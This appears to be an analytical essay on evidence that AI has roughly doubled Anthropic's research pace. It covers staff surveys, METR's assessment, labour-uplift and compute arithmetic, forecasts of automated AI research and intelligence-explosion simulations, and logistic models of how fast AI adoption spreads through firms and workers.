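Anthropic staff reported that they worked four times faster with AI in spring 2026. By October, the average speed-up reported for the strongest internal model was about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

It is unclear what those who voted had in mind. Under the strict definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold uplift would mean that Anthropic gained as much from its AI tools as it would from having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that the company's models achieved this. But an employee who finishes a coding task in a quarter of the usual time might still report a fourfold gain.

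The wording of a survey question makes a large difference to the answers. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times faster with AI, but estimated that it raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold, depending on the question. People save the most time on tasks they would otherwise have done less of or not done at all, so speed tends to overstate value. Participants estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027.

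Even careful respondents can mistake a slowdown for a speed-up. In METR's 2025 experiment, which randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Their inexperience with the tools, which Anthropic's staff would not share, explains part of this. But METR (2026) cited such results in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and people's poor record of answering such questions.

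METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February 2026 it explained why the results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026), and those developers probably benefit from it the most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not measure some developers' time accurately. The refusals bias the measured speed-up downwards, so experiments probably understate the gain, while surveys probably overstate it.

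### AI's share according to METR

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by about a fifth without AI. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff have no consensus on the question.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Hiring is harder to rule out, and one researcher named it as probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

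AI is mostly helping researchers rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR also judges that factors other than AI played a large role when the pace first rose in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This is possible, but the effect on the pace depends on what happened to the other factors. If they persisted while AI's contribution grew, the pace should have kept rising throughout the year. If the pace stayed level at about twice the old rate, they must have faded roughly as fast as AI's contribution grew. The published slope is an average over the whole year, so it can't show which of these happened.

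### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more.

AI has sped up the growth of algorithmic efficiency but not of training compute, so any speed-up in the growth of effective compute has to come from efficiency. If efficiency provided a share s of past progress, it must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast as before to double the overall rate. That is 3 times as fast if efficiency provided half of past progress and 2.5 times if it provided two-thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

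Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress and that compute stays on its old path. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so speeding it up 2 to 3 times requires between 2² and 3² times as much labour, or 4 to 9 times.

Ideas also get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the required uplift is perhaps tenfold. That is like giving each researcher ten days of work time for every calendar day, which would help far more than giving each of them nine assistants.

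The last step, the correction for harder ideas, could matter as much as any other part of the calculation, and its size depends on r. Suppose that efficiency used to triple each year and has grown at 2.5 times that pace for four months. It is then about 1.7 times higher than it would have been at the old pace. If r is 1, research effort has to be 1.7 times greater to make up for the harder problems, and since labour supplies only half of that effort, labour has to be 3 times greater. This raises the required uplift from about 6 to about 19. If r is 1.89, the estimate for language models, the required uplift rises to about 11, close to Cotra's figure.

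Cotra notes that the estimate of ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff reported. The match is weak support because Cotra calls the estimate of ten very uncertain and the twelvefold figure comes from emoji votes. Both figures are also far above Kwa's 2.5. Labour uplift may have risen quickly between spring and October, but part of the gap could also come from assuming that experiment compute stayed on its old path.

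### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges that assumption. When a company's researchers suddenly become more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each additional chip for experiments is more valuable to the company. It would be odd for the company not to increase its experiment compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but compute for experiments is separate and may still have grown faster.

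Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's equation. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the company responds by multiplying its experiment compute by K, software progress rises by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

Labour has contributed 55 per cent of the gain and compute 45 per cent, measured on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. AI's own work then accounts for 44 per cent of the acceleration (0.80 × 0.55) and additional compute for 36 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent has other causes.

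This also changes how much labour uplift is needed. The table repeats the earlier calculation with and without the additional compute. In both cases, software progress runs at 2.5 times its old pace, and labour and compute matter equally.

| Point in time | Labour uplift needed if compute stays on its old path | Labour uplift needed if compute rises in step with it |
|---|---|---|
| When the faster pace begins | 6.3 | 2.5 |
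| Four months later, with r at 1.89 | 11 | 3.3 |
| Four months later, with r at 1 | 19 | 4.3 |

The second column is consistent with the emoji polls, and the third is much closer to the code count and the spring survey. Neither match is strong enough to decide between the two columns, but a tenfold uplift is not the only way to explain a doubled pace.

Tadepalli's result depends on the assumption that a company can keep adding compute without each extra unit costing more. In practice, the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training runs and paying customers, and each additional chip is harder to get or spare than the last. The table below shows how the split changes if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises by a fixed factor with every doubling. It uses the same equation and assumes that the company values every unit of software progress equally.

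| Rise in the cost of extra compute with each doubling | Growth in experiment compute if labour uplift is tenfold | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | 44% |
| 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 56% |
| 2-fold | 2.3-fold | 62% |
| 4-fold | 1.6-fold | 68% |

A tenfold increase in compute over the old trend within about a year is hard to believe, since the world's stock of AI computing power grows only 3.3-fold a year and a company can move its existing chips into research only once. A 2.5-fold increase is much more plausible. The writer Benjamin Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and that growth would pay for a great deal of hardware. Tadepalli's account is therefore most convincing if labour uplift is modest. If uplift is ten or more, compute probably could not grow enough to match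 it, and AI's share would be well above 44 per cent.

Tadepalli considers other ways that AI could deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, one possibility is that Anthropic moved compute into research too slowly to matter. For AI to get 80 per cent of the credit it shares with compute, the company would have to have made less than a third of the ideal shift a year into the acceleration. Tadepalli finds this implausible, because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions such companies make. Another possibility is that labour matters far more than the exponent of 0.55 implies. But companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests the opposite.

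The disagreement with METR may be partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added experiment compute only because AI had made it worth having, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and the whole 80 per cent should be attributed to AI. The smaller figure measures what AI's work would have achieved on its own. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have meant the broader measure, which includes the effect of the added compute.

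The broader figure is better for predicting progress while Anthropic can keep expanding its experiment compute. The narrower figure is needed to judge self-sustaining acceleration, which by definition gets no help from additional compute. It is also the relevant one for regulation, because limits on research compute would slow progress much more if compute causes 36 per cent of the acceleration than if it causes none.

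In a third case, the compute would have grown anyway. A company with rapidly rising revenue and a new supply of chips might have expanded its experiments even if its researchers had become no faster. That part of the acceleration would then not count as AI's contribution under either definition.

### Evidence that would decide between the two accounts

The most informative record would be a monthly one of the compute Anthropic has used for experiments since early 2024, excluding final training runs and serving customers. Cotra's arithmetic holds only if that compute stayed near its old trend, and Tadepalli's only if it rose above the trend by about as much as labour uplift. Anthropic has chosen compute allocation as one of its three public measures, but a snapshot from 2026 can't be used to tell whether growth changed. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between capabilities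 and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR reached a conclusion.

The order of events would help show whether AI prompted the company to expand its experiment compute, or whether revenue or a chip delivery made the expansion possible. If experiment compute began to climb in 2025, before staff noticed much benefit from AI, the company was probably expanding for other reasons. Internal planning documents might even include managers' reasons for requesting more compute.

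Waiting times for compute are an easier check on the speed-up. If researchers produce ideas six times faster and compute stays on trend, each idea gets a sixth of the compute it would otherwise have had, so researchers must wait longer or run smaller experiments. One staff member told METR that only ideas and compute, not code, now limited the work. Yet METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the coming year. These could both be true if Anthropic has been adding compute as researchers need it, or if researchers have learned to get the same information from smaller experiments. Records of the size of each experiment would show which had happened.

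An experiment could measure labour uplift without relying on opinions. Developers refuse to work without AI, but they might agree to use last year's model for a few weeks. A company could randomly assign older and newer models to research teams, hold each team's compute fixed, and count the improvements that still help when tested in a larger training run. An uplift near ten would support Cotra's account. An uplift of three or four would mean that much of the speed-up came from compute, hiring or some other factor.

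Comparisons between companies are also possible, but less clean. If a competitor used equally capable models in its research but could not get more chips, the speed-up in its progress would show AI's direct effect. METR's lower figure for all developers may contain such evidence, but extracting it would require knowing each company's experiment compute and which internal models its researchers were using at the time.

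## Projecting the acceleration forward

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is compatible with forecasts that differ by years, because it doesn't show how the pace will change from here or how much more progress AI needs before it can replace human researchers.

### Three ways to extend a doubled pace

Anthropic now makes about twice as much progress per year as it averaged before October 2025. If that pace holds, the next two years will bring about as much progress as four years at the old pace.

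If the pace instead doubles every year, it will reach 4 after one year and 8 after two. Total progress after t years is then

2 × (2^t − 1) ÷ ln 2

which comes to 8.7 old-pace years after two years.

The gain could also fade. Suppose that the speed-up researchers get from AI stops growing, while staff and compute keep growing as before. Suppose also that efficiency used to triple every year and supplied half of all progress. For the overall pace to have doubled, efficiency must now be growing three times as fast as it used to. If ideas get harder to find in proportion to efficiency (β = 1), then after t years efficiency will have risen by a factor of

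1 + 3 × (3^t − 1)

The gain is 7-fold after one year and 25-fold after two, compared with 3-fold and 9-fold at the old pace. A 25-fold gain would have taken 2.9 years at the old pace. Averaging those 2.9 years with the two years' worth of progress from training compute gives about 2.5 years of progress at the old pace. The table shows total progress measured this way.

| Time from now | Pace holds | Pace doubles every year | Gain fades |
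|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Pace after 2 years (old pace = 1) | 2 | 8 | 1.04 |

Cotra argues that AI's help must keep growing just to hold the pace of progress constant, so assuming a constant pace is less cautious than it may look. With r at 1.89, holding the pace for another year would take about ten times today's labour uplift if experiment compute stayed on its old path, or about three times if compute rose in step with labour. The speed-up that Anthropic staff reported tripled between spring and October, which would be fast enough, but the later figure comes from the emoji polls. Progress would start to slow if labour uplift levelled off, and the public data show no sign of that yet.

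In a feedback loop, the pace of progress depends on how good AI has become, not on the date. Suppose the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, as it roughly did over the past year. The next doubling would then take about nine months, the one after that about four, and the entire infinite series of doublings would fit into a year and a half. Training time and other delays would interrupt this well before the end, but the first year would still bring up to 3.4 years' worth of progress at the old pace.

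A forecaster also needs to know how far away the milestone is. The next table shows how many calendar years three possible distances would take.

| Distance in old-pace years | Pace holds | Pace doubles every year | Gain fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 9.5 |

The choice of projection matters much more when the milestone is far away. All three projections reach a close milestone soon, but a fading gain brings the date of a distant one forward by only about half a year.

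### Why a year of data can hardly tell a step from a curve

METR's figure is an average over a year. The pace may have doubled in October 2025 and stayed there, or it may have climbed steadily over the year from the old pace to three times that. Either way, Anthropic would have made as much progress by October 2026 as in two years at the old pace.

The two paths are furthest apart halfway through the year, when the step has produced 1.0 old-pace years of progress and the climb 0.75. If an old-pace year is worth about 14 ECI points, the recent public rate, the gap is 3.5 points. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Claude Fable 5 alone extends about 3 points either way, and few models come out in a year to average out such errors.

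The next six months should be more informative. A pace that stayed at 2 times the old one would add as much progress as 1 year at the old pace, while a pace that climbed from 3 to 4 times the old one would add as much as 1.75 years. The two scenarios would then differ by about 10 points, three times the biggest gap between them in the past year.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that time horizons were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

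Time horizons have since become less useful for this purpose. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its predecessor's horizon was about five hours, so the interval is consistent with anything from almost no improvement to a thirteenfold gain.

The forecast for superhuman AI changes by a year or two depending on whether the speed-up in AI research was a one-time jump or keeps growing. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) writes that superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 if the speed-up stays twofold, and finds 2027 increasingly plausible if it grows to fourfold and then eightfold.

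### Cotra's one-year extrapolation

Cotra calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she doesn't predict that it will. She calls it "a reasonable default expectation" that automation will keep speeding researchers up, but describes the extrapolation to a date as naive. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, takes her to be acknowledging with the word "naively" that the extrapolation is oversimplified.

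In the compounding version above, a year brings at most as much progress as 3.4 years at the old pace, so superintelligence could arrive within a year only if it were no further away than that. Training time makes this harder, since only about four three-month generations fit into a year, and each would have to bring almost a year's worth of progress at the old pace.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

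In 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

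The group's most important evidence was METR's assessment. The group estimates that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. (If the pace is 2 and other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2, the ratio is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.) That speed-up came five months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put its probability below 4 per cent.

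They then forecast the milestone in several ways.

| Method | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic has published | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
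| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software progress sustains its own acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, yet they still give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The forecast of 2027 therefore depends more on the judgement that the milestone is close than on a compounding speed-up. Someone can accept that the pace has doubled and still reject the date by arguing that the last steps to replacing every researcher are harder than these trends imply.

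The methods give similar results partly because they share evidence, much of it from Anthropic and some of it from staff's own impressions. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had based their model on time horizons without knowing which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Because of this weakness, they came to prefer coding uplift. They extrapolate how far uplift exceeds 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help.

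The February date is the weakest because the group got it by keeping only the simulations that matched a speed-up that was very unlikely under its model. This mismatch may mean the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the milestone moved later, because growth since May had been slower than in most of the simulations they had kept.

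The date also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI's own work. If Tadepalli is right that the share is only 44 per cent, the speed-up to match would be about 1.3 (2 ÷ 1.56) instead of 1.7.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought simulates what would happen after full automation, so its results have no calendar dates. The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. This starting point is less demanding than the AI Futures Project's milestone, because it doesn't require AI to match the best human researchers. The simulation assumes that compute then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check for safety or legal problems.

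Three parameters drive the results:

| Parameter | Range | Median or central finding |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2, with about a 60% chance that progress initially accelerates |
| Room for software to improve before it reaches its limits | A factor of 10^6 to 10^16 | 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute |

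The value of r already allows for a shortage of experiments by assuming that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. The simulation proceeds one doubling at a time:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how much extra parallel labour helps. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero when software can improve no further.

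With a median speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days instead of three months. If software can improve by a factor of 10^10, or about 33 doublings, r falls from 1.2 to below 1 after the first six. Acceleration would therefore last about two months, after which progress would slow from a very high speed. A year at an eightfold pace would bring eight years' worth of software progress, which counts as four years of overall progress because the simulation assumes that software supplied half of past progress.

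Forethought ran the simulation many times with different values from these ranges:

| Amount of overall AI progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Making thirty years of progress in one year would require either software gains of about 30 orders of magnitude or a different kind of AI that improved without such gains.

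These percentages are mostly careful guesses. One source for the initial speed-up was a survey of just five researchers, whose estimates for overall progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold. The distance to the limits is even less certain. Forethought estimates that training would have to become about 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning, and guesses how much further software could go. The simulation also holds compute constant, which probably makes it too slow, and leaves out pauses for human checks, which makes it too fast.

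Fully automating AI development could compress several years of progress into one, even if the acceleration soon ended, because much of the gain would come from the initial speed-up.

### Where slower forecasts differ

Davidson, who also works at Forethought, accepts that AI has strengthened the feedback, but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that the acceleration will continue. METR's results count against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but they do not test the more moderate possibility that compute will limit progress to several times today's pace. Some methods may also work only in ever larger training runs. Davidson concludes that "it could still go either way".

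Others expect the software improvements themselves to run out earlier. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would continue beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. That is about three doublings, far fewer than in the simulation. Neither side can directly measure how much room for improvement remains.

People also disagree about which skills AI needs to take over AI research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* pointed out in 2025 that the AI 2027 scenario relies on strong coding agents developing into research agents that understand experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn later found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than experts, which makes that assumption more credible, at least for short tasks with a clear score.

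In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate with Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan saw no evidence that more compute alone would make agents reliable. He said that an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding would be very convincing, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Linch responds to this kind of doubt by noting that AI already speeds up research a great deal but still struggles to run a medium-sized internet business. AI research may therefore be more like mathematics than entrepreneurship. If so, unreliable shopping agents are weak evidence of when research will be automated, but they may be better evidence of when AI can do everything else.

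In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Past data are noisy, and small differences in acceleration can change the date considerably. But if nobody slows development, Mowshowitz would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028.

Some forecasts have moved earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) went within months from expecting superintelligence to be most of a decade or more away to expecting it by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Many people were reacting to the same METR assessment, so these changes do not independently confirm the faster forecasts.

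### Deliberate delay

Companies or governments could also choose to slow progress. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

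That is only 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, plausibly because researchers can keep looking for better methods and use them in the later training run. If all capabilities research stopped for six weeks and then resumed unchanged, every later milestone at the company would come about six weeks later, whichever projection was right.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This delay applies to every round of the feedback and would make a three-month round about 15 per cent longer. Progress should slow by less than that, because researchers can use the previous model in the meantime.

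A small delay like this one need not invalidate a forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown. But if several companies stopped large training runs and cut research for months, that assumption would no longer hold, and a missed date would not count as evidence against the forecast.

### What to check during 2027

The best test would be for METR to repeat its assessment with the same method and baseline. The table gives the average pace that each projection implies for Anthropic from December 2026 onwards, where 1 is the pace before October 2025.

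| What to measure | Pace holds | Pace doubles every year | Gain fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pace up to June 2027 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Average pace up to December 2027 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Labour uplift by December 2027, with r at 1.89 | About 3 to 10 times today's | Higher still | About the same as today's |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure behind its current estimate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. That is too much uncertainty to tell the three figures for June apart. By December, it should be easier to tell a rising pace from a fading one. June could be decisive only if the pace has been climbing steadily since October 2025 and is already about 3, because its average over the next six months would then be about 3.5.

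The public ECI is a weaker check because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. If the public ECI stops rising, the cause could be slower progress or fewer releases.

The AI Futures Project's full model will look too aggressive if leading companies still need human researchers well into the second half of 2027. If they still need them at the end of 2027, the project's forecast will have been wrong, and its method based on self-reported uplift, which points to mid-2028, will look better than its other methods. One sign that a company no longer needs human researchers would be that it has plenty of money but doesn't want to hire even excellent ones.

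Cotra's compounding case would require superintelligence by about November 2027. Well before then, researchers should be getting much more help from each new model, and new generations should be arriving faster or bringing larger gains. Forethought's simulation can be tested only once a company fully automates its research. That company's software efficiency would then double in about 11 days at the median speed-up, or in six weeks at the bottom of the range.

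## Estimating how fast adoption follows capability

Even if AI takes over all AI research in 2027, most people will notice only as they and their employers start using the resulting models. This process, called diffusion, has its own speed. A hospital that wants an AI system has to choose one, connect it to patient records, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Better models shorten some of these steps much more than others.

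### The adoption curve

A new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. Economists describe this with an S-shaped curve, the logistic:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here s is the share of possible users who have adopted by time t, t0 is the date when half of them have, and k sets how fast adoption spreads. The curve arises when people copy one another, because new adoptions then depend on both how many users can be copied and how many people are left to persuade, so ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s).

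Dividing adopters by non-adopters makes k easier to interpret:

s / (1 − s) = e^(k(t − t0))

The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by a factor of e^k every year. As adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent, the ratio rises 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. This takes ln(81)/k years, or about 4.4/k.

| k | Yearly growth in the ratio of adopters to non-adopters | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 90% |
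|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3-fold | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6-fold | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 7.4-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The formula assumes that everyone adopts eventually. Early data are a poor guide to whether they will, because adoption that stops at 40 per cent begins almost the same way as adoption that reaches everyone.

AI also keeps changing while it spreads, and each new capability has its own adoption curve. A company that gave its staff a chatbot in 2024 counts as an adopter, even if it has never tried the agents of 2026. Faster progress can widen the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it. Suppose firms take three years to start using a new capability. With the frontier rising by 14 ECI points a year, their use trails it by 42 points. If the frontier rises twice as fast and the delay stays the same, the gap grows to 84 points.

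### What sets the speed

| Influence on k | How it works | What better AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Buyers wait until the benefit clearly exceeds the price | The same result gets cheaper |
| Integration | Someone has to connect AI to existing software and data | AI can operate the software or build the connection |
| Trust | Buyers want to see it work for somebody like them | Errors become rarer, but rare errors take longer to measure |
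| Skills | People need practice to learn what AI is good for | Models need less careful instructions |
| Liability | Someone has to answer for mistakes | Little, until courts and insurers settle who pays |
| Regulation | Some uses need approval, and the law forbids others | AI can prepare the evidence, but officials still have to decide |
| Competition | Firms hurry when rivals gain an advantage | A larger advantage puts more pressure on the rest |

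The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) provides evidence on several of these from a survey that asked nearly 14,000 American workers which of their main tasks they do with AI. Based on their type of work, 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would be expected to use AI, but only 16.8 per cent do. There were similar shortfalls in other jobs centred on sensitive records. A more capable model may not increase adoption much where privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter most.

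Adoption also depends on users' skills. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, while age, education and sex explain little of the difference. The economists think people are learning from experience, which would make adoption deepen over time even if the models stopped improving. But people who find AI especially useful probably also start earlier, so the effect of practice may be smaller than it appears in the survey.

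### How better AI could speed up its own adoption

People use most business software through a screen, keyboard and mouse. An agent that can do the same needs no special connection to each program. AI was still weak at using a computer by sight in early 2026, as METR's time horizons showed. It has been much better at programming, so for now it may help more by writing the code that connects two systems.

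Suppose a company needs 24 months to put AI to serious use: 3 to choose a system, 9 to integrate it, 6 to train staff and 6 for legal and security approval. If AI cuts the first two steps to one month each and training to four months, the project takes 12 months. If AI makes every step except approval instant, the project still takes six months.

Halving the length of a project roughly doubles k if firms wait to see a competitor succeed before they start, because each round of copying then takes half as long. If firms have all decided to adopt already, shorter projects bring the whole curve forward by a year without making it steeper.

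Falling prices also help adoption. If running costs keep falling 3.2-fold a year, one of the estimates Tadepalli used, a job that costs $10 today will cost about $1 in two years. This matters most for agents that run all day and less for chatbots, which are already cheap compared with an employee's wages.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by months. A six-month lag is about 7 ECI points at the recent public rate, or 14 if the frontier moves twice as fast. Having open models only months behind limits how long a developer can charge a high price for a capability or withhold it by delaying a release. A hospital or bank can also run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep its records in-house. But a few months is a short delay compared with the years adoption takes, and access to a capable model is not the main obstacle for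 most firms.

Rapid improvement can also slow adoption. A company that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to postpone an expensive integration, particularly if the new model might make that work unnecessary.

### Trying AI and relying on it

Adoption figures depend heavily on the survey question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys from late 2025, in which about 18 per cent of American firms and 41 per cent of workers used AI. In another survey from the same period, reported by country in ITPro, 78 per cent of American firms used AI.

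The 18 per cent figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks. It counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the share to 32 per cent, according to Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Differences in question wording and in who answers presumably explain much of the remaining gap.

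The table separates broad measures of use from stricter ones.

| Group | Broad measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| American workers, Gallup, February 2026 | 50% use AI at work | 28% use it at least a few times a week, and 13% daily |
| American workers, Real-Time Population Survey, spring 2026 | 45% use it for their jobs | 39% used it last week, and it assisted 6.3% of all working hours |
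| ChatGPT users, late 2026 | More than 1.2 billion a week | More than 100 million pay |
| Firms in four countries, winter 2025–26 | 69% use AI | Senior executives average 1.5 hours a week |

Gallup found that 50 per cent of US workers had used AI at work at least once in a year, up from 21 per cent in mid-2023, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Fewer than a third of those users use it daily. The St. Louis Fed found a similar pattern by task. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks are done with AI by most of the people who do them.

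Paying for a service is a rough sign of relying on it. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, in February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The share of weekly users who paid rose from about one in fifteen in February to about one in twelve by December.

Outside the United States, use is very uneven. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, up about one percentage point in three months. In *微软报告* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports Microsoft's averages as 28.8 per cent for the richer global North and 16.2 per cent for the South, and says the gap is widening. Microsoft's figure for the United States is 33.0 per cent, but the Real-Time Population Survey finds that 62 per cent of American adults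 use generative AI. Microsoft's world figure might therefore also be too low.

Adoption by governments is harder to track because the Census survey covers only businesses, and the headline figures from worker surveys do not separate public employees from other workers. Some of the influences on k are probably weaker in government. A tax office, for example, has no competitor that can take its customers. Procurement rules and legal duties also lengthen the steps that AI is least able to shorten.

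### Estimating k from the surveys

Any two readings from the same survey give an estimate of k. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts adoption among all American firms at 17.3 per cent in November 2025 and 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in a little under eleven months, so k is about 0.5. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for working hours.

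| What the survey measures | Change | k | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms with 250 or more staff, early 2026 to October 2026 | About 30% to 40.7% | 0.7 | 6 |
| All American firms, November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.5 | 9 |
| American adults, August 2024 to May 2026 | 45% to 62% | 0.4 | 11 |
| American workers using AI for their jobs, same period | 33% to 45% | 0.3 | 15 |
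| Working-age people worldwide, second quarter of 2026 | About 17.8% to 18.8% | 0.3 | 16 |
| Share of American working hours that AI assists, 2024 to 2026 | 4.1% to 6.3% | 0.3 | 17 |

If k stays at 0.5, half of American firms will be using AI by about the end of 2028 and 90 per cent by 2033. The hours people work with AI are increasing more slowly than the number of firms that use it, so heavy reliance would come later.

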